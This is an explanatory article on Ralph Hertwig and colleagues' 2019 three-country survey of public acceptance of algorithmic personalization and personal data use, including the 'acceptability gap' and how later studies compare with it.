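# Ralph Hertwig's survey research on public attitudes toward algorithmic personalization

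## What did the survey ask, and whom?

Algorithmic personalization is the use of machine-learning programs to fit what a person sees online to data about that person. It shapes search results, shop recommendations, advertising and news feeds, so most people who go online encounter it many times a day. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Online Environments*, illustrate it with two invented users. Ben dislikes violent films. Should his film service suggest a chainsaw horror film anyway? Anna likes to share news stories with her friends. Should her social media feed supply her with exciting stories that suit her politics but are false? In both cases, a program detects a preference and acts on it. Ben would probably welcome that. Anna might too, but she would be getting false stories and passing them on to her friends.

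In 2019 five researchers set out to learn where the public draws the line between such cases. Anastasia Kozyreva, Stefan Herzog, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and Ralph Hertwig worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, and Stephan Lewandowsky at the University of Bristol. *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online*, the main article on the survey, gives two reasons for doing it: platforms design their algorithms and collect data with very little public involvement, and regulators who want to respect people's attitudes have to know them first. Most earlier studies had also looked at either personalized services or data privacy, although the services rely on personal data.

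The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, funded the survey through a planning grant to Hertwig, Lewandowsky, Herzog, Tina Eliassi-Rad and Awais Rashid. The project's subtitle was "Accepting Customization while Resisting Micro-Targeted Manipulation". Political microtargeting is the use of personal data to aim political messages at narrow groups or individuals. The subtitle nearly summarizes what the survey later found, so the team clearly had the contrast between welcome and unwelcome personalization in mind before collecting any answers. An entry in the foundation's project database, for €148,000 from June 2019 to May 2020, matches the grant in theme and dates but names no grantees. The database also lists what looks like the follow-on grant, for €1,440,300 from February 2021 to December 2025.

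Hertwig was one of the five grant holders, designed the study with the other four authors, and helped write it up. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and Herzog managed the research, and Herzog analyzed the data. Kozyreva and Herzog contributed equally as lead authors.

Hertwig is a cognitive psychologist who has directed the institute's Center for Adaptive Rationality since 2012, and most of his work concerns how people judge and decide with limited time and information. He has studied heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore most of the available facts and often do well anyway. He has also compared people who read the odds of a gamble, who give rare events too much weight, with people who learn the odds by playing, who give them too little. With Till Grüne-Yanoff he distinguished nudging, which steers people's choices, from boosting, which strengthens their own competence to decide. His biography for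 a later event, *Reclaiming individual autonomy and democratic discourse online*, lists boosting "in the online and offline world" among his research interests, and the survey is part of the online work. So is *How behavioural sciences can promote truth, autonomy and democratic discourse online*, a 2020 companion paper he wrote with Lorenz-Spreen, Lewandowsky and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which examines how citizens and governments could build an online environment that favors truth. One idea, as the Max Planck Society's *From clickbait to transparency* describes it, is to give users the tools to check facts themselves. The survey has the more modest aim of finding out what people's preferences are, which anyone who wants to help them act on those preferences online needs to know.

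The German data appeared first, in February 2020, as a report in English and German. Most Germans accepted customized entertainment, search results and advertising but were unhappy about the data used to customize them. Herzog called this "a clear discrepancy" in the press release, Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Helpful Customization or Furtive Manipulation?* (2020). In an August 2020 preprint, Kozyreva and colleagues added Great Britain and the United States, introduced the term "acceptability gap" for the discrepancy, and measured it person by person for the first time. *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* received the manuscript on 8 October 2020, accepted it on 12 April 2021 and published the final article on 14 May 2021. The anonymized data and analysis code are public.

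### Who answered

Dalia Research, a Berlin polling company, ran the survey online. It surveyed 1,065 people in Germany from 13 to 27 September 2019, then 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States that November, for a total of 3,216. All respondents were between 18 and 65, which matters because acceptance of personalization mostly falls with age.

The company used quota sampling. In this method, a pollster uses population statistics to set how many people of each sex, age and education level the sample should contain, then takes volunteers until the categories are full. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people from a known list, and everyone on it has a known chance of selection. A quota sample resembles the population on the characteristics the pollster chose but may not match it on others. Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2018), on a study that used three commercial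 vendors of such samples, adds that people without internet access cannot take part and that the vendors do not disclose their exact recruitment methods.

Dalia Research's *Democracy Perception Index 2018* (2018) describes recruiting respondents through more than 40,000 apps and mobile websites, from news and shopping to sports and games. Dalia probably found the 2019 respondents in much the same way, although the publications on the survey give no details. If so, the respondents were willing to answer a pollster's questions inside an app. They may therefore be a little more relaxed about handing over data than their neighbors, but nothing in the survey can confirm this. Nearly all of them were used to the big platforms, as only 1% of the Germans, and 2% in each of the other countries, had used none of Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, Google, Amazon and eBay in the past year.

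After the fieldwork, the researchers used post-stratification weighting to correct any mismatch the quotas had left. If a group makes up less of the sample than of the population, each answer from that group counts for slightly more than one. The largest visible correction concerned education in Germany, where the raw sample contained 205 people with a university degree or the equivalent. After weighting they counted as 226, or about 1.1 each on average. Elsewhere the weights changed almost nothing, because the quotas had already brought the sample close to the population on age, gender and education. Weighting on those same three characteristics could not correct any other difference between app users who answer surveys and everyone else.

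For a sample of 1,000, Kozyreva and colleagues give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This is the textbook figure for a percentage near 50:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.031$$

For a subgroup of 100 people the margin grows to about 10 points, and for a comparison between two of the countries it is a little over 4. However, the formula assumes random selection, and quota sampling is not random. Under the current code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), a pollster with a non-probability sample may report a measure of precision only with a detailed account of the model behind it and of how the pollster validated its assumptions. That version of the code came out seven years after the survey, so it would be unfair to treat the missing account as a breach. Still, the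 3 points are best read as a minimum, because they cover random sampling error but not any error that comes from who volunteers.

### What people knew about AI

The questionnaire was long for one that people fill in on a phone. The German version had 42 questions, including the demographic ones and a final comment box, and half the respondents finished within 5.6 minutes, or about eight seconds a question. That pace is reasonable because many of the items are only a word or two long, but it left little time to deliberate over each answer.

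The survey opened with a list of terms, and respondents ticked those they more or less understood. They ticked "artificial intelligence" most often (86% in Germany, 74% in Great Britain and 67% in the United States), followed by "targeted/personalized advertising" (70%, 58% and 50%). Only 34% in Germany and 12% in each of the other countries ticked "recommender systems", the name for programs that pick out films, products and posts for a user. Some of the German lead on this term may come from translation. The German questionnaire used *Empfehlungsdienste*, roughly "recommendation services", which a person can half understand on first sight, while the English term is jargon. Translation cannot explain the German lead on "artificial intelligence", because the German term is a literal equivalent. All of these figures are self-reported, and respondents did not have to define any of the terms.

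Respondents then read that, for this survey, AI technologies meant self-learning programs that "analyze people's personal data in order to customize their online experience". This is far too narrow as a definition of AI, since it leaves out a chess program or a machine that reads X-rays. It works as a definition of algorithmic personalization, so the answers that follow are best understood as views on personalization. The definition also told all respondents that customization uses personal data before they rated anything as acceptable or not.

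Given the definition, respondents ticked the situations in which they thought such technologies were common. They ticked smart assistants such as Siri and Alexa most often (70% in Germany, 66% in Great Britain, 63% in the United States), followed by the ranking of search results (59%, 52%, 48%) and advertising on social media (57%, 56%, 55%). Only 44%, 43% and 44% ticked the social media news feed, one of the most heavily personalized things on the internet. The team also included two items with little or no personalization, Wikipedia articles and the website of a local restaurant, and a clear majority correctly left them unticked.

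These figures probably understate what people knew. In a tick-all-that-apply list, an empty box can mean "no", "not sure" or "I stopped reading", so a respondent who rushed could seem ignorant about news feeds but well informed about Wikipedia. Answers to the next question give this some support. Respondents were told that AI often helps choose the posts they see, then asked for the main criteria. The topics and content a user has previously shown an interest in were ticked by 55% of Germans, 63% of Britons and 66% of Americans. Many people seem to have had a decent idea of how a feed works without thinking of it as AI.

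### The three acceptability questions

The core of the survey is 28 ratings, which the team sorted into three components of personalization. Services are what a company personalizes, such as film recommendations. Information means facts about a person, such as age or religion, whether the person supplied them or a program inferred them. Data are records of what a person did, such as a location history. Information and data overlap in practice, because a platform can infer a user's political views (information) from their likes (data).

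| Component | How acceptable is it for... | Items rated |
|---|---|---|
| Services (9) | websites, social media included, to "collect and use data" on a person and on what that person did online before, in order to provide the item | commercial advertising; political campaign messages; local events; people to follow or befriend; restaurants and shops; films or music; social media posts; search results; newspaper front pages |
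| Information (11) | online platforms to use the item "to create personalized advertising" | gender; age; ethnicity; marital status; household income; personality; political views; religious views; sexual orientation; personal events such as a pregnancy; personal tragedies such as a death in the family |
| Data (8) | web services and applications to "record and use" the item | browsing and search history; purchases; location history; videos watched; typing and scrolling behavior; whom one communicates with and how often; content of emails and messages; likes and shares |

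Each item had the same four answers: "not acceptable at all", "not very acceptable", "somewhat acceptable" and "very acceptable". There was no neutral or "don't know" option, so people without an opinion had to choose one side.

The three questions differ in wording as well as in the items they list. The services question mentions data collection, so respondents who accepted film recommendations were also accepting, at least nominally, that a website collects data to produce them. The information question concerns only advertising. Someone who objects to the use of their age for advertising might not mind a film service using it to choose films, but the answers do not show whether this is so. The data question names no purpose, so respondents had to judge the recording of their location history without being told what they would get in return. They could imagine the data improving a map or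 going to a data broker. Comparing services with information or data therefore also compares a named benefit with advertising or with no stated benefit, which makes the acceptability gap harder to interpret.

Small differences between the English and German versions matter for comparisons between countries. The last data item in English is "likes and shares on social media". In German it is *Likes und Beiträge*, likes and posts, and a person's own posts can reveal much more than a shared link. In a later question about how much people worry about their data privacy, the second-strongest answer is "somewhat concerned" in English but *ein bisschen besorgt*, "a little concerned", in German, so a German could choose it while being less worried than a Briton who gave the equivalent answer.

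The remaining questions covered behavior and politics. Respondents ticked which privacy settings they had checked or adjusted in the past year on services such as Google and Facebook, and which protective tools they currently used, such as ad blockers or private browsing. Then they placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left-wing) to 7 (right-wing), which let the team check whether attitudes to personalization varied with political leaning.

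## Which kinds of personalization and data use did people accept?

Most people in all three countries accepted film and music recommendations, including 77% of Germans, 84% of Britons and 88% of Americans. Most also found it unacceptable for a service to record the content of their emails and messages, including 84% of Germans, 81% of Britons and 72% of Americans. The other 26 items mostly fell in between. The table shows a selection and combines "somewhat acceptable" and "very acceptable" answers. Everyone else who answered rejected the item.

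| % who found it acceptable | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Services** | | | |
| Film and music recommendations | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Search results | 63 | 60 | 71 |
| Commercial advertising | 51 | 62 | 67 |
| Newspaper front pages | 48 | 46 | 60 |
| Social media posts | 43 | 49 | 62 |
| Political campaign messages | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| **Information, for advertising** | | | |
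| Gender | 64 | 63 | 74 |
| Age | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Political views | 29 | 41 | 51 |
| Household income | 23 | 34 | 40 |
| Personal tragedies | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| **Data** | | | |
| Likes and shares | 43 | 54 | 65 |
| Videos watched | 44 | 52 | 62 |
| Location history | 31 | 43 | 45 |
| Content of emails and messages | 16 | 19 | 28 |

Acceptance depended on what was being personalized. It was 28 to 38 points lower for personalized front pages than for film recommendations, even though much the same kind of program can rank films and newspaper stories. Political messages were the least accepted service, with 61% of Germans, 61% of Britons and 51% of Americans against them. But this opposition was fairly mild. Only 27% of Germans, 28% of Britons and 23% of Americans called personalized political messages "not acceptable at all", while 69%, 61% and 52% said that about recording emails.

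Kozyreva and colleagues conclude that people in all three countries oppose personalization in political campaigning. This is too strong for the United States, where 51% opposed it. With a margin of error of at least 3 points, the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 54%, so opinion may be evenly split, and in their results they write "approximately half". The data only partly support their conclusion that Germans and Britons oppose personalized news. A clear majority of Germans (57%) rejected personalized social media feeds and a narrow majority of Britons (54%) rejected personalized front pages, but the 51% of Britons against personalized feeds and the 52% of Germans against personalized front pages are within the margin of error of half. The feed item also asked about "posts", so some respondents may have been thinking of posts by friends rather than news. In the United States, a clear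 majority (62%) accepted personalized feeds.

Age and gender were the only facts about a person that a majority in every country accepted being used. Most Americans also accepted the use of their personality (68%), marital status (62%), ethnicity (57%) and events such as a pregnancy (55%) for advertising. In every country, the use of household income met more resistance than the use of religious views or sexual orientation.

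In Germany, 69% of respondents rejected the use of their location history, as did 57% in Britain and 55% in the United States. Even more (77%, 66% and 60%) rejected the use of records of whom they communicate with and how often. British and American respondents were much more accepting of the use of their likes and shares, perhaps because other users can usually see them. Germans were more reluctant, which may be partly because the German version of that question was worded more broadly.

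### Country and age

Americans were the most accepting on nearly every item, and Germans were usually the least. Similar shares of people in all three countries were somewhat or very concerned about their data privacy (82% of Americans, 82% of Germans and 81% of Britons). Privacy law cannot explain the whole pattern, because the same European regulation applied in Germany and Great Britain in 2019, but the British accepted several uses of data that the Germans rejected.

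Acceptance of personalized services, personalized information and data use declined with age, except among American men, whose acceptance rose slightly until about age 40 and then fell. The survey included no one over 65, so it probably overstates acceptance among adults as a whole.

A later study gives some idea of by how much. Bon, Dommett and colleagues (2024), in *Are Certain Types of Microtargeting More Acceptable?*, used surveys from around three elections, with 3,956 Americans in 2020 and 4,920 Germans and 1,264 Dutch respondents in 2021. Their samples had no upper age limit. Respondents rated how acceptable it was for political campaigners to use each of nine kinds of personal information to target voters, on a four-point scale much like the 2019 one. The team then estimated how age, gender, education, politics and background each shifted the ratings. In Germany each additional year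 of age lowered the log odds of a more accepting answer by about 0.02 for most kinds of information. Suppose that people over 65 are on average 33 years older than the 2019 respondents, and that half of the younger group accept some item. The expected share among the older group is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.02\times 33}} \approx 0.34$$

or 34%. If people over 65 make up about a quarter of German adults, including them would lower overall acceptance from 50% to about 46%. The American age effect was about half as large, so the correction there would be nearer 2 points. This assumes that age works the same way for film tips as for campaign targeting, which nobody has shown. It is also a correction for all adults, and among internet users, who are younger, it would be smaller. Still, the direction is fairly safe, and it slightly helps the claim that Americans oppose personalized political messages.

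### Is there a left–right divide?

Kozyreva and colleagues report no political polarization in any of the three countries. They averaged each respondent's ratings for services, information and data, and compared the averages across seven groups from far left to far right. The groups at the ends are much smaller than those in the middle. Germany had 517 people in the center, 29 on the right and 27 on the far right. A percentage based on 27 people has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the survey could easily miss a moderate difference. About half of each sample chose the center, and this group probably includes people with no particular politics as well as convinced moderates. An average over eleven kinds of information can also hide a disagreement about one or two of them.

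The team also describes people across the political spectrum as equally concerned about privacy. That is roughly true if "somewhat" and "very" concerned are counted together, but 58% of the 101 far-right Americans were very concerned, compared with 41% of the 89 on the far left. This 17-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce in groups of that size (the margin is about 14 points), and it ran in the same direction in Germany and Great Britain. It is one comparison picked out of many, so it does not prove much, but the data do not support a word as strong as "equally".

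With larger samples, Bon and colleagues did find that people further to the right were more accepting of campaigners using some personal information. In Germany, this was true for ethnicity, relationship status, sexual orientation, religious views and major life events. In the United States it was true for relationship status, religious views, personality profiles and life events, and in the Netherlands for ethnicity, religious views and political views. They found no reliable difference for the remaining kinds of information.

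The largest German effect was for religious views, at 0.09 in log odds for each step on an 11-point left-right scale. About 32% of Germans accepted this use. If someone in the middle of the scale has a 32% chance of accepting it, the chance is about 23% at the far left and 43% at the far right. Few people are at either end, and a typical center-left voter and a typical center-right voter differ by about 8 percentage points. Averaged over all nine kinds of information, the German effect is 6 or 7 percentage points from one end of the scale to the other.

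The two results therefore hardly conflict. The 2019 survey compared averages between small groups, where a difference of 6 or 7 points would barely show up. It can support the claim that left and right do not form opposing camps, and the later data are consistent with that. The models of Bon and colleagues explain very little of the variation in people's answers, even with age, gender, education and several other characteristics added. Left and right did not reliably differ in Germany or the United States on the item about political views, where one might most expect a partisan split.

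Vliegenthart, Vrielink and colleagues (2024), in *Citizens' Acceptance of Data-Driven Political Campaigning*, found the same left-right difference in 25 countries. In February 2023, their 14,390 respondents each read three short descriptions of a targeted political ad and judged them on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were 0.07 higher for each step to the right on an 11-point political scale. The difference from one end to the other was 0.7, which is less than half a standard deviation. These figures are averages over countries where "left" and "right" can mean quite different things.

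Education, ethnicity and migration background may matter more than politics. The 2019 survey showed no noteworthy link between education and acceptance, but Bon and colleagues found that Germans who had finished upper secondary school were clearly less accepting of most kinds of targeting than those with the least schooling. Black Americans and Germans with a migration background were more accepting than others of nearly everything except the use of political views. The 2019 questionnaire had no questions about ethnicity or migration, so it could not have detected these differences.

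### Political views: 71% against, 71% in favor

In 2019, 71% of Germans said it was unacceptable to use a person's political views for personalized advertising. Two years later, about 71% of the Germans who gave Bon and colleagues an opinion said it was acceptable for campaigners to use political views to target voters. German opinion is unlikely to have reversed in two years.

One difference between the surveys is how they handled people without an opinion. Bon and colleagues offered a "don't know" answer and left it out of their percentages, while in 2019 such people had to pick a side. Of all the Germans Bon and colleagues asked, 61% accepted the use of political views, 25% rejected it and 15% did not know. Leaving out the last group raises acceptance to 71%, compared with 29% in 2019. Even if everyone in that group would have picked "unacceptable", acceptance would still be 61%, so this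 difference can explain at most 10 of the 42 points between the surveys.

Most of the rest probably comes from who wanted the information and why. The 2019 question was about "online web platforms" creating personalized advertising, which most people would take to mean ads for products. A shop has no obvious reason to know how its customers vote, but a party looking for supporters does. The other items fit this explanation well. Between the two surveys, German acceptance of using gender fell from 64% to 44%, and gender is more useful for selling shoes than for winning votes. Acceptance of the remaining seven kinds of information in both surveys moved by 8 points or fewer. If Germans had become more relaxed, or if the "don't knows" were the main cause, acceptance should have risen for all of them.

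The American figures are consistent with this. Acceptance of using political views rose from 51% in the 2019 survey to about 78% among respondents who gave an opinion in Bon and colleagues' survey. Acceptance fell or stayed the same for every other kind of information.

Bon and colleagues expected people to distinguish observable facts, such as age and gender, from private ones, such as religion, and they treated political views as an exception because they are used to mobilize voters. They consider the results broadly in line with this. But most German and Dutch respondents rejected the use of gender and rated it about the same as relationship status. Relevance to the purpose seems to explain people's answers better than observability does.

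How the campaign gets its information matters too. The 2019 survey's item on political campaigns, which 61% of Germans rejected, described websites collecting data about "you and your past online activities". Bon and colleagues described campaigners trying to reach "different groups of voters" and did not mention data collection. They had also just asked respondents to tick the kinds of information they thought campaigns already used, which could make the practice seem normal. In a 2020 Pew survey that they cite, 77% of Americans objected to social media companies using people's online activity to show them campaign ads. However, *I always feel like somebody's watching me* (Gibson, Bon and Dommett, 2024) suggests that Americans may accept political microtargeting more than earlier studies indicate. These findings can both be right because the survey questions were so different.

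Vliegenthart and colleagues tested some of these influences in an experiment that randomly varied parts of the ad's description. An ad from a party the respondent liked scored 0.20 points higher on the seven-point scale than one from a party they disliked. Targeting based on emailing behavior, location and employment history scored 0.07 lower than targeting based on social media use. Both effects are small. Respondents also rated the third description they read 0.12 lower than the first, whatever it contained, which the researchers said was probably due to fatigue. Both versions of the targeting involved tracking, so the experiment does not show how people would react to a party that used only their age. The average rating was 3.24, slightly on the disapproving side of the midpoint.

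### More recent surveys on AI, news and advertising

Americans were more accepting in 2019, but in a later survey they also rated safeguards in AI services higher than Germans did. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 what mattered to them in choosing an AI service. Americans gave more weight to accuracy (6.0 against 5.1 out of 7), preventing harmful content (5.7 against 5.3) and reducing bias (5.5 against 4.8). The countries did not differ significantly on whether AI should promote an aspirational view of society. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch link the American scores to greater use of AI. Americans may also just tend to choose higher numbers in surveys, which would explain part of their lead in acceptance in 2019. The near-ties on the aspirational question and on privacy concern in 2019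 count against this.

Interest in personalized news looks limited. The Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) describes newsrooms that hope AI will help them win back people who avoid the news, especially young people. According to Press Gazette, the most popular options in the institute's survey were AI summaries of articles, which interested 27% of people, and AI translation, which interested 24%. Some worried about missing important stories. These percentages are much lower than the 46% to 60% who accepted personalized front pages in 2019, but people can accept a feature that doesn't interest them.

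The same caution applies to a Spanish figure from November 2026. MarketingNews' *Solo el 7% de los españoles percibe utilidad o cercanía* (2026) reports that only 7% of Spaniards see usefulness or closeness in AI-personalized ads, while 36% express discomfort and 89% want brands to be open about using AI in advertising. Few people were enthusiastic in 2019 either. Majorities in Great Britain and the United States accepted personalized commercial advertising, but only 12% of Britons and 21% of Americans called it "very acceptable", as did only 10% of Germans.

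## What is the acceptability gap, and how solid is it?

The acceptability gap is the difference between how acceptable a person finds personalized services and how acceptable the same person finds the use of information or data about them. To calculate it, Kozyreva and colleagues turned the four answers into numbers: 0 for "not acceptable at all", 1/3 for "not very acceptable", 2/3 for "somewhat acceptable" and 1 for "very acceptable". They averaged each respondent's numbers to get an acceptance level for services ($A_S$), for information ($A_I$) and for data ($A_D$). Each respondent then has two gaps:

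$$G_I = A_S - A_I \qquad\qquad G_D = A_S - A_D$$

Take an invented respondent, Clara. She finds four of the nine services somewhat acceptable, four not very acceptable and one not acceptable at all, so her acceptance level for services is

$$A_S = \frac{4\times\frac{2}{3} + 4\times\frac{1}{3} + 1\times 0}{9} \approx 0.44$$

Clara's ratings average 0.39 for the eleven kinds of information and 0.25 for the eight kinds of data. Her gaps are therefore 0.05 for information and 0.19 for data. The team counted any positive difference as a gap, so she has both, but her information gap would have disappeared if she had rated two kinds of information one step higher.

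Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents had both gaps, 84% to 89% had at least one, and 13% to 16% had neither. (The last two ranges do not quite fit together, because 89% with at least one gap would leave 11% with none, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

Even tiny differences count as gaps, so chance alone would produce many of them. If people felt the same about services, information and data, and their three averages differed only through random noise, services would rank highest for about a third of respondents, giving them both gaps, and in the middle for another third, giving them one. About 67% would therefore have at least one gap. This makes the figure of 84% to 89% less impressive than it seems, but the share with both gaps is still about twice the 33% expected by chance.

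The team measured the gap in each country by comparing medians. The median acceptance level for services was higher than the medians for information and data by about a quarter of the scale in Germany and a fifth in Great Britain. In the United States, the difference was a sixth for information and a fifth for data. The article equates the largest of these gaps with one step on the rating scale, which slightly exaggerates it. The scale has four answers with three steps between them, so each step is a third of the scale and the German gap is about three-quarters of a step. That is still large. To close a data gap of a quarter of the scale, a respondent would have to rate six of the eight kinds of data one step higher.

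The gap did not depend on age or gender. Averaging the responses assumes that the four possible answers are evenly spaced, but the gap does not depend on that assumption either. In their first German report, Kozyreva and colleagues used each person's median answer instead of the average and found the same gap.

### Would a different list of items have closed it?

The team picked items to represent common practices, but there is no official list, and another team might have picked differently. Tips about films, restaurants and local events raise the average for services, while personal tragedies and the content of emails lower the averages for information and data.

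One way to test how much this matters is to remove the items that widen the gap most. The table uses the percentages for each item from Kozyreva and colleagues' preprint. The top half averages all the items, and the bottom half leaves out each country's three most accepted services, three least accepted kinds of information and three least accepted kinds of data.

| Average % who accepted an item | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
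|---|---|---|---|
| **All items** | | | |
| Services | 59 | 64 | 72 |
| Information | 36 | 45 | 55 |
| Data | 34 | 42 | 49 |
| **Without the most helpful items** | | | |
| Services | 50 | 54 | 64 |
| Information | 41 | 50 | 61 |
| Data | 41 | 48 | 55 |

With all the items, services lead by 17 to 25 points. With the shortened lists, they lead by 9 points in Germany but by only 3 or 4 points over information in the other two countries. This test is deliberately biased against finding a gap, yet services still lead in all six comparisons. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly reliable, but its size depends heavily on which items the questionnaire includes.

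A fairer test compares a service with the kind of data it would most naturally use. Film and music recommendations were acceptable to 77% of Germans, 84% of Britons and 88% of Americans, but only 44%, 52% and 62% accepted a service recording the videos they watch. For restaurant and shop recommendations, the figures were 77%, 82% and 89%, compared with 44%, 47% and 51% for recording purchases. These gaps of 26 to 38 points are larger than the gaps between the full averages, so an unlucky choice of items cannot fully explain the acceptability gap.

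The matched items also give a minimum for how many people accepted film tips but rejected the recording of videos. Only 44% of Germans accepted the recording, so at most 44% can have accepted both, and at least 33% must have accepted the tips but not the recording. The minimum is 32% in Great Britain and 26% in the United States.

The gap does not appear for every pairing of a service with the data it uses. Personalized political messages were acceptable to 39% of Britons and 49% of Americans, and the use of political views for advertising was acceptable to 41% and 51%. People who dislike a service have no reason to find it more acceptable than the use of the data behind it.

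### Did the wording create it?

The three questions were about different purposes, which is a more serious problem than the choice of items. The information question was only about advertising, so the closest comparison is with personalized commercial advertising, which gives a smaller gap. The share of people who accepted such advertising was 12 to 17 percentage points higher than the share who accepted the use of their information for it, averaged across the kinds of information. In Germany, more people accepted the use of their gender or age for advertising than accepted personalized commercial advertising.

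The word "advertising" may have put people off less than one might expect. Leszczynska and Baltag (2024), in *Can I have it non-personalised?*, showed 3,436 people an offer for a music, shopping or news app. Every version of the app collected the same data, including browser history and date of birth. Some participants read that the app would use the data to personalize its own service, and others read that it would use the data to show third-party ads on the same subject. The researchers expected people to be more willing to share data for the service, but found no significant difference. For the music app, average willingness was 3.68 out of 7 for the service and 3.59 for ads. The median answer was "slightly unwilling" for both purposes in all three apps.

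Leszczynska and Baltag point out that earlier surveys, including the one from 2019, varied the content along with the purpose. People may prefer film tips to ads because the tips are more useful. Their own participants were volunteers from an online panel, mostly under 45, who rated their willingness to share data rather than whether the practice was acceptable. Still, random assignment makes their study better evidence about purpose than any comparison between questions in the 2019 survey.

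The data question, which gave no purpose, is more vulnerable. Boerman, Kruikemeier and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2017) describe two relevant experiments in their review *Online Behavioral Advertising*. In one, people were more accepting of targeted ads when a website said it was free in return for their data than when it said the data would make the ads more relevant. In the other, people saw more risk and unfairness when a website shared their data with outside companies than when it kept the data within its corporate family. Respondents in 2019 who assumed a purpose or recipient they disliked probably gave lower ratings.

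But many people still object to data collection when a survey question names a benefit. *Tracking Walls, Take-It-Or-Leave-It Choices, the GDPR, and the ePrivacy Regulation* (2017), by Zuiderveen Borgesius, Kruikemeier and colleagues, reports a survey that asked 1,235 Dutch adults about two conditions for using a website for free. Of those surveyed, 64% found it unacceptable to let other companies collect personal information in exchange, while 45% found it unacceptable to see ads.

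Question order could also have contributed to the gap, since the questions about services came first and tired respondents may give lower ratings. But the fatigue effect that Vliegenthart and colleagues found in their advertising experiment was 0.12 on a seven-point scale, or about 2% of the range. An effect several times larger would still leave most of the gap.

A new survey that named the same purpose in all three questions would give a much better estimate of the gap, but nobody seems to have published one, or any other direct replication. The finding about services has held up reasonably well. In 2025 the Reuters Institute found that majorities across 27 markets were comfortable with automated selection of music and online television, while about half were comfortable with it for news and fewer for social media. That question did not mention data, so it does not measure the gap.

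### Is it inconsistent to accept the service and reject the data?

Researchers knew of this contrast before 2019. In *Let's Do It at My Place Instead?* (2014), Kobsa and Knijnenburg wrote that many users welcome personalized services but are reluctant to provide the information these require. They were studying a possible solution, in which a person's own phone does the personalizing and sends no data to the company.

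As their example suggests, a person can want the service and object to the data collection without contradicting themselves. Kozyreva and colleagues describe the data as "required" for the services, which is too strong for many of the items. A film service, for example, does not need to read anyone's emails. A respondent who would let it use their film ratings but not their location has a coherent view, and their answers would still show a gap. The team itself cites studies in which recommendations stayed as good with less data.

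Many people seem to think that companies collect too much data. In a reader survey in *Personalization, Privacy, and Me* (Narayanan Kutty, 2021), over 63% said that companies collected more data than good personalization needed, 10% said they collected the right amount, and 23% did not know. Readers of an article about personalization do not represent the general public, so the exact figures do not mean much. *Snakes and Ladders*, a paper on AI in physical shops, cites earlier research with similar findings. Customers may be comfortable giving information that is relevant to what they want, but they resist when it is sensitive or when they lack control over its use.

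The matched items are harder to reconcile, because viewing history is an obvious source for film recommendations, but a person might still prefer to tell the service what they like. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked about this kind of choice for chatbots in *PRISM-X*. They re-recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. After a new round of conversations, participants rated six ways of personalizing a chatbot from 0 to 100 on usefulness, comfort and their sense of autonomy. Methods that use people's explicit judgments or stated preferences averaged 74, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological characteristics averaged 52.5.

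The service was the same in each case, so the difference of about 22 points comes from how the chatbot learns about the user. Participants also rated the inferred methods higher for usefulness than for comfort or autonomy. For example, they valued what chat history could do but felt it gave them less control. This pattern looks very much like the 2019 gap. The sample may exaggerate the difference, since participants had twice agreed to spend time giving chatbots explicit ratings.

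The experiment also casts some doubt on how much individual data a good service needs. Kirk and colleagues had participants try several chatbots without knowing which was which. Participants rated a chatbot trained on their own past ratings only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one trained on everyone's ratings together. Most of the improvement over the standard model came from learning what people in general liked. Results could differ for film recommendations, because tastes probably vary more in films than in chatbot answers.

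### Conflicting values or lack of awareness?

Kozyreva and colleagues say that the reasons for the gap are unclear and offer two possibilities. One is that people value both privacy and personalized services but have no common measure for comparing them. In daily life they have to choose, so they use the service and act as if they had found an acceptable trade-off. In a survey, they can approve of the service and still object to the loss of privacy. The other possibility is that people accept personalized services without realizing how much personalization depends on data.

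To support the second explanation, the team cites a Pew finding that 74% of Americans did not know Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits. *Smartphones in mental health*, a review that cites the same survey, makes clear that the figure is for American Facebook users, and adds that 51% were uncomfortable with being classified this way. The survey is decent evidence that people do not know the details of what platforms do.

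However, the services question mentioned data collection, so complete ignorance of it cannot explain the gap. Inattention or partial knowledge still might. Some respondents may have skimmed the opening words, which were the same for all nine services. Others may have known that services use data but not considered that this could include their location or the way they type until the survey listed these things.

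If lack of awareness were the main reason for the gap, telling people what data a service uses should make them lose interest in it. Aguirre, Roseth and Santamaria (2024) tested this in *Does Reluctance to Share Personal Data Reduce Citizen Demand for Personalized Services?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank. They offered 2,813 people two hypothetical public services, a university subsidy and an annual medical checkup. One randomly chosen group read about the benefits, and another also read that the government would need personal information from other public institutions, such as income for the subsidy and details of their last clinic visit for the checkup.

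The disclosure lowered interest by 3.0 percentage points for the subsidy and 2.8 for the checkup. More than nine in ten people who read it still wanted each service. Leaving out the detailed description of the benefits had a larger effect. A third group read the disclosure without that description, and its interest was 5.0 points lower for the subsidy and 6.1 points lower for the checkup than that of the group that read both.

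This counts against lack of awareness as the main explanation, though not decisively. A university subsidy is worth far more than a film recommendation, and people may expect a government to need their income to decide who qualifies. The participants were subscribers to the bank's email lists, 65% had a postgraduate degree, and only 5.1% of those invited completed the survey. Aguirre and colleagues also asked about interest, not acceptability. A person can want a subsidy and still find it unacceptable for the government to look up their work history, as the conflicting-values explanation would predict.

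*Data Privacy and Digital Demand* (2022) supports that explanation more directly. It combines survey answers with records of what the same people did when they could exchange personal data for digital services. Those with stronger privacy concerns authorized more data sharing because they also wanted the services more, which seems to have outweighed their concerns.

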